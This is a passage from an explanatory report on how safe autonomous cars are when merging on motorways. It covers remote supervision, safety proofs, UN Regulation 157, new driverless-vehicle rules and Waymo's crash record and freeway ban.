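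That ratio comes from short requests for advice, so it doesn't show that remote supervision already works at scale or that 70 people could drive the fleet's merges. It also can't be used to calibrate the loss formula, because every company refused to disclose how often its staff step in, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office in its report on their replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

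The delays would matter more for remote driving than for advice. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines. A remote driver at an American centre would see the road as it was 150 milliseconds earlier, and a command would take another 150 to reach the car. A car at 30 m/s would travel 9 metres in that time, or 15 metres if the driver were in the Philippines, not counting the driver's reaction time. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

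The people giving advice also make mistakes. The same report describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Waymo's cars are supposed to reject unsafe advice, so the car's check failed too. A supervisor merging a car at motorway speed would have less time to notice an error.

### When many cars call at once

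The loss formula assumes that calls arrive independently, so surges in different places coincide only by chance. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 broke this assumption for Waymo, whose cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and that the surge in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

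The delays also affected other road users. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, including an ambulance held up for 40 minutes. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

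Motorway merges would also cause surges in calls. Fog, a crash or the end of a football match can send many autonomous cars to the same ramps, while dense traffic raises the share of merges that the test flags. In the worked example, tripling the calls raises the uncovered share from 0.17 percent to 21 percent. Hickert and colleagues limit their analysis to free-flowing motorways and exclude roads where congestion regularly builds up around the merge point. A company could size its team for the worst hour on record, as the Californian simulation does for one ordinary Wednesday, but that record would not have included the December power cut.

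## How cars on public roads are shown to be safe enough

No carmaker or robotaxi operator is known to run cars on public roads with a published proof that the cars will not cause a collision while merging. Some companies have published driving rules that come with proofs, and others have tried reachable-set checks on test cars. Regulators ask for fixed tests or, in the newest rules, for a documented argument that the car is safe. Operators mostly point to their crash rates as evidence of safety.

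### Formal rules in industry

Mobileye describes RSS as part of the driving software in SuperVision, a hands-off system that still needs an attentive driver and that the Chinese brand Zeekr sells in its cars. Production cars may therefore follow the RSS rules, but to apply the safety proof to them, engineers would have to show that the software follows the rules and that the proof's assumptions about sensors and drivers hold on the road.

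In 2019 Nvidia, which sells computers and software for automated driving, published a similar scheme called the Safety Force Field. Each road user has a safety procedure, which is roughly to brake to a stop along its present path. A car's claimed set is the places and times it would occupy while doing this. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, both cars have to start braking, and cars never collide if they all follow this rule. A claimed set is much smaller than an occupancy set because it leaves out the possibility that a driver accelerates or swerves. Like RSS, the scheme relies on human drivers to brake when necessary.

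Full reachable-set checks are still at the research stage. The BMW that Pek and Althoff drove was a test car. The Technical University of Munich's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes the university's project with Ford on the same verification loop and mentions no production car.

### Stating the assumptions

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the control bounds that a proof assumes. Jack Weast, Koopman's co-author on the gap in the RSS formula, chaired the group that drafted it. For common driving situations, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model must make assumptions about. When the autonomous car follows another, for example, the model needs a figure for the hardest braking of the car in front. When it moves in ahead of another car, the model needs figures for the rear driver's response time and how hard that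 driver then brakes.

The standard sets no values, so two companies can both comply while one assumes that the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the other assumes 8 m/s². At 25 m/s, their assumed stopping distances for that car differ by 13 metres. The standard makes such differences visible, so a regulator can ask about them, but it doesn't show which figure is right.

### The cut-in test in UN Regulation 157

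Some regulations do contain figures. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-like roads until they prompt the human driver to take over. According to the United Nations, it has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties. It first allowed up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h and adds rules for changing lanes.

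The regulation requires the car to avoid a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment is more than

w / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where w is the closing speed in metres per second. Multiplying by w turns this into a distance, w²/12 + 0.35w. That is the space a car needs to lose its closing speed if it responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the autonomous car is doing 25 m/s and the other car 20 m/s, the distance is 3.8 metres. The safe distance in the earlier cut-in example, at the same speeds and with slightly better reactions and brakes, was 21.6 metres.

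The figures differ because the test applies only if the other car holds its speed after moving in. In reachable-set terms, the regulation sets the bound on that driver's braking to zero. The test also applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Another clause covers the worst case, in which the lead car brakes as hard as it can, but not if that car has just cut in and left less than the normal following distance. Neither clause therefore covers a driver who cuts in closely and then brakes hard. Pek and colleagues give the car a deadline for restoring a safe distance, so it also has no proof of safety during those few seconds. The regulation's general duty to cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision still applies.

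An annex gives guidance on which crashes count as preventable, using two models of a competent and careful human driver. A crash is unpreventable if the model driver would also crash in a simulation of the same situation.

- **First model:** The driver notices a car that strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches about 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.
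- **Second model:** The driver anticipates danger and brakes gently at first. This model uses a safe-distance formula much like the RSS one, with a response time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and hard braking at 6.

The second model also limits the other car's braking to 7 m/s². The regulation therefore contains the kind of control bound that reachable-set methods use, though SPOT's default is 8 m/s². From 25 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 5.6 metres less than one braking at 7 m/s², so a following distance based on the lower figure could be that much too short.

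Some of Regulation 157's figures come from braking rules, not from studies of drivers. In a February 2021 UN report, archived on GlobalAutoRegs, Korea's expert noted that the regulation took its reference deceleration values from Regulation 13-H, the UN's braking rule for passenger cars. A braking rule sets the minimum braking a car must achieve. That minimum is a sensible basis for what the autonomous car can expect from its own brakes, but a proof about the car in front needs the hardest that car could brake.

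### The rear driver in a lane change

The regulation's lane-change rule is the part closest to a merge. The autonomous car may not force an approaching driver in the target lane to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the distance between the cars must never fall below what the autonomous car covers in one second. The approaching driver has 0.4 seconds before braking if the autonomous car was visibly moving sideways for a second before it crossed the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. With the shorter time, the distance needed behind the autonomous car is

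0.4 (v_r − v_A) + (v_r − v_A)² / (2 × 3) + v_A

where v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_A that of the autonomous car. If the rear car is no faster, the distance is what the rear car covers in one second. The last column of the table repeats the RSS distances from the section on single-lane checks.

| Rear car | Autonomous car | Regulation 157 | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m | 74 m |
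| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 31 m | 116 m |
| 34.7 m/s | 24.7 m/s | 45 m | 161 m |

The regulation's distances, unlike the RSS distances, do not allow for an emergency stop by the autonomous car just after it merges, or for a rear driver who accelerates before responding. A car that kept the regulation's 25 metres behind it and the earlier 22 metres in front would need a gap of 2.3 seconds, counting the cars' lengths, instead of the 4.3 seconds needed for the provably safe distances. In random traffic of 1,200 cars an hour, 47 percent of gaps are at least 2.3 seconds long and 24 percent are at least 4.3 seconds long.

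The regulation is stricter about cars out of sight. If the sensors detect no car in the target lane, the system must assume there is one at the limit of its rearward view, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Orzechowski and colleagues also place an imaginary car at the edge of the visible area, but the regulation assumes a higher speed. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, an autonomous car must be able to see 96 metres back before changing lanes at 25 m/s, and 129 metres back at 20 m/s.

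### Rules for driverless cars in late 2026

Cars approved under Regulation 157 can leave difficult situations to a human driver, but robotaxis have no driver. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles require the system to handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in the conditions it is designed for, and to anticipate cut-ins. Their performance requirements don't specify a maximum braking rate to assume for other cars. The manufacturer sets the criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable, taking into account accident data and how competent, careful people drive.

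The EU also limits such vehicles to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to the legal text on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. According to the text, the limit should be lifted first for automated valet parking, which doesn't involve merging on motorways. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the approval rules in March.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. One version of the rules is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is for countries, such as the United States, that work under a separate agreement. The first version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month,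 but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The new rules move away from figures like those in Regulation 157. According to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It could include a reachable-set proof, and the manufacturer would then have to defend the proof's control bounds, but the rules don't require a proof.

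The UN rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, which could make merging difficult, since a merging car often makes someone else slow down. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a British proposal for guidance that would treat joining from an on-ramp as normal interaction, even if other drivers have to adapt their speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a ban on disturbing others for much the same reason.

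The United States has not adopted the global rules into its own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country can adopt all, part or none of them. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

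In its comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, says that comparing a system with a "competent and careful human driver" isn't enough without objective criteria. It also warns that safety cases could become little more than the manufacturer's own word if nobody independent reviews them. The same concern applies to proofs. A manufacturer could prove that its car is safe if drivers behind it always brake at 6 m/s², and only a reviewer who questioned that assumption would discover how much it leaves out.

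### What crash rates can show

Waymo publishes the most extensive record of any operator. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's count, they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

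An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the direction of these figures. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. However, the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo's cars drove mostly on slower streets.

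This evidence contains little about merging. The institute's study covers a period when Waymo did not drive on highways. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them the following May, so those rides can account for only a small part of the 271 million miles. Infobae's account gives no separate crash rate for freeways or merges. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director points out that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe, so a low crash rate in town can't substitute for one on the freeway.

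Crash rates are also much less certain for rare events than for common ones. An Arizona newspaper report, *Data*, gives Waymo's figures for Phoenix, where its cars had driven 68.6 million miles by the end of 2025:

| Crashes per million miles in Phoenix | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.98 | 0.58 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first row represents about 40 crashes, compared with the 136 human drivers would have had, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The second represents a single crash, compared with about seven for human drivers. With only one event, the true rate could be as high as 0.08, so the improvement could be anywhere from small to very large. The national figure for serious crashes is more precise because it covers four times as many miles.

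Collecting enough data is harder for merges alone. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one merge in a million ends in a crash takes about three million merges without a crash. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week. If one ride in ten included a freeway merge, three million merges would take about 60 weeks, and Waymo would probably have changed the software by then.

A proof covers combinations of actions that nobody has recorded, but it doesn't show how often drivers exceed the bounds it assumes or how often the sensors miss a car. Crash rates reflect both, because they include crashes from any cause.

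Crash rates also include collisions that the proof deliberately leaves out. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that the institute counted crashes Waymo's cars may not have caused. In September 2025, according to the Arizona report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit them. A guarantee of legal safety would normally exclude such a collision.

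### The freeway halt of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and said that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

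Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by pausing freeway rides in May and recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Its recall report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

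Waymo isn't known to use a reachable-set proof, so the halt isn't evidence against such proofs, but one would not have addressed the failure. A closed lane may contain no road users for hundreds of metres, so a path through it can pass a check against road users' occupancy sets. Once the sensors detected workers further on, the check would include their occupancy sets and the car might stop in time, but it would already be inside the closure.

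Engineers could add closed lanes to the places the car must avoid, as Leung and colleagues added a wall to their simulation. The proof would then depend on the car recognising a closure from cones, signs and flashing lights, the step that failed. An escape manoeuvre has a similar weakness, because a hard shoulder that the map marks as a safe place to stop may be full of workers and machinery.

Regulation 157 lists road construction among the events for which the system should ask the driver to take over. A robotaxi has to deal with it alone or with advice from remote staff, and the EU's rules for driverless vehicles require the system to detect and respond to road works.

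The problem did not show up in crash statistics either. In the federal crash data, the Arizona report found no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, although Waymo had paused freeway rides there because of construction sites. The DMV acted on incursions in which nobody was hurt. Before it lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.
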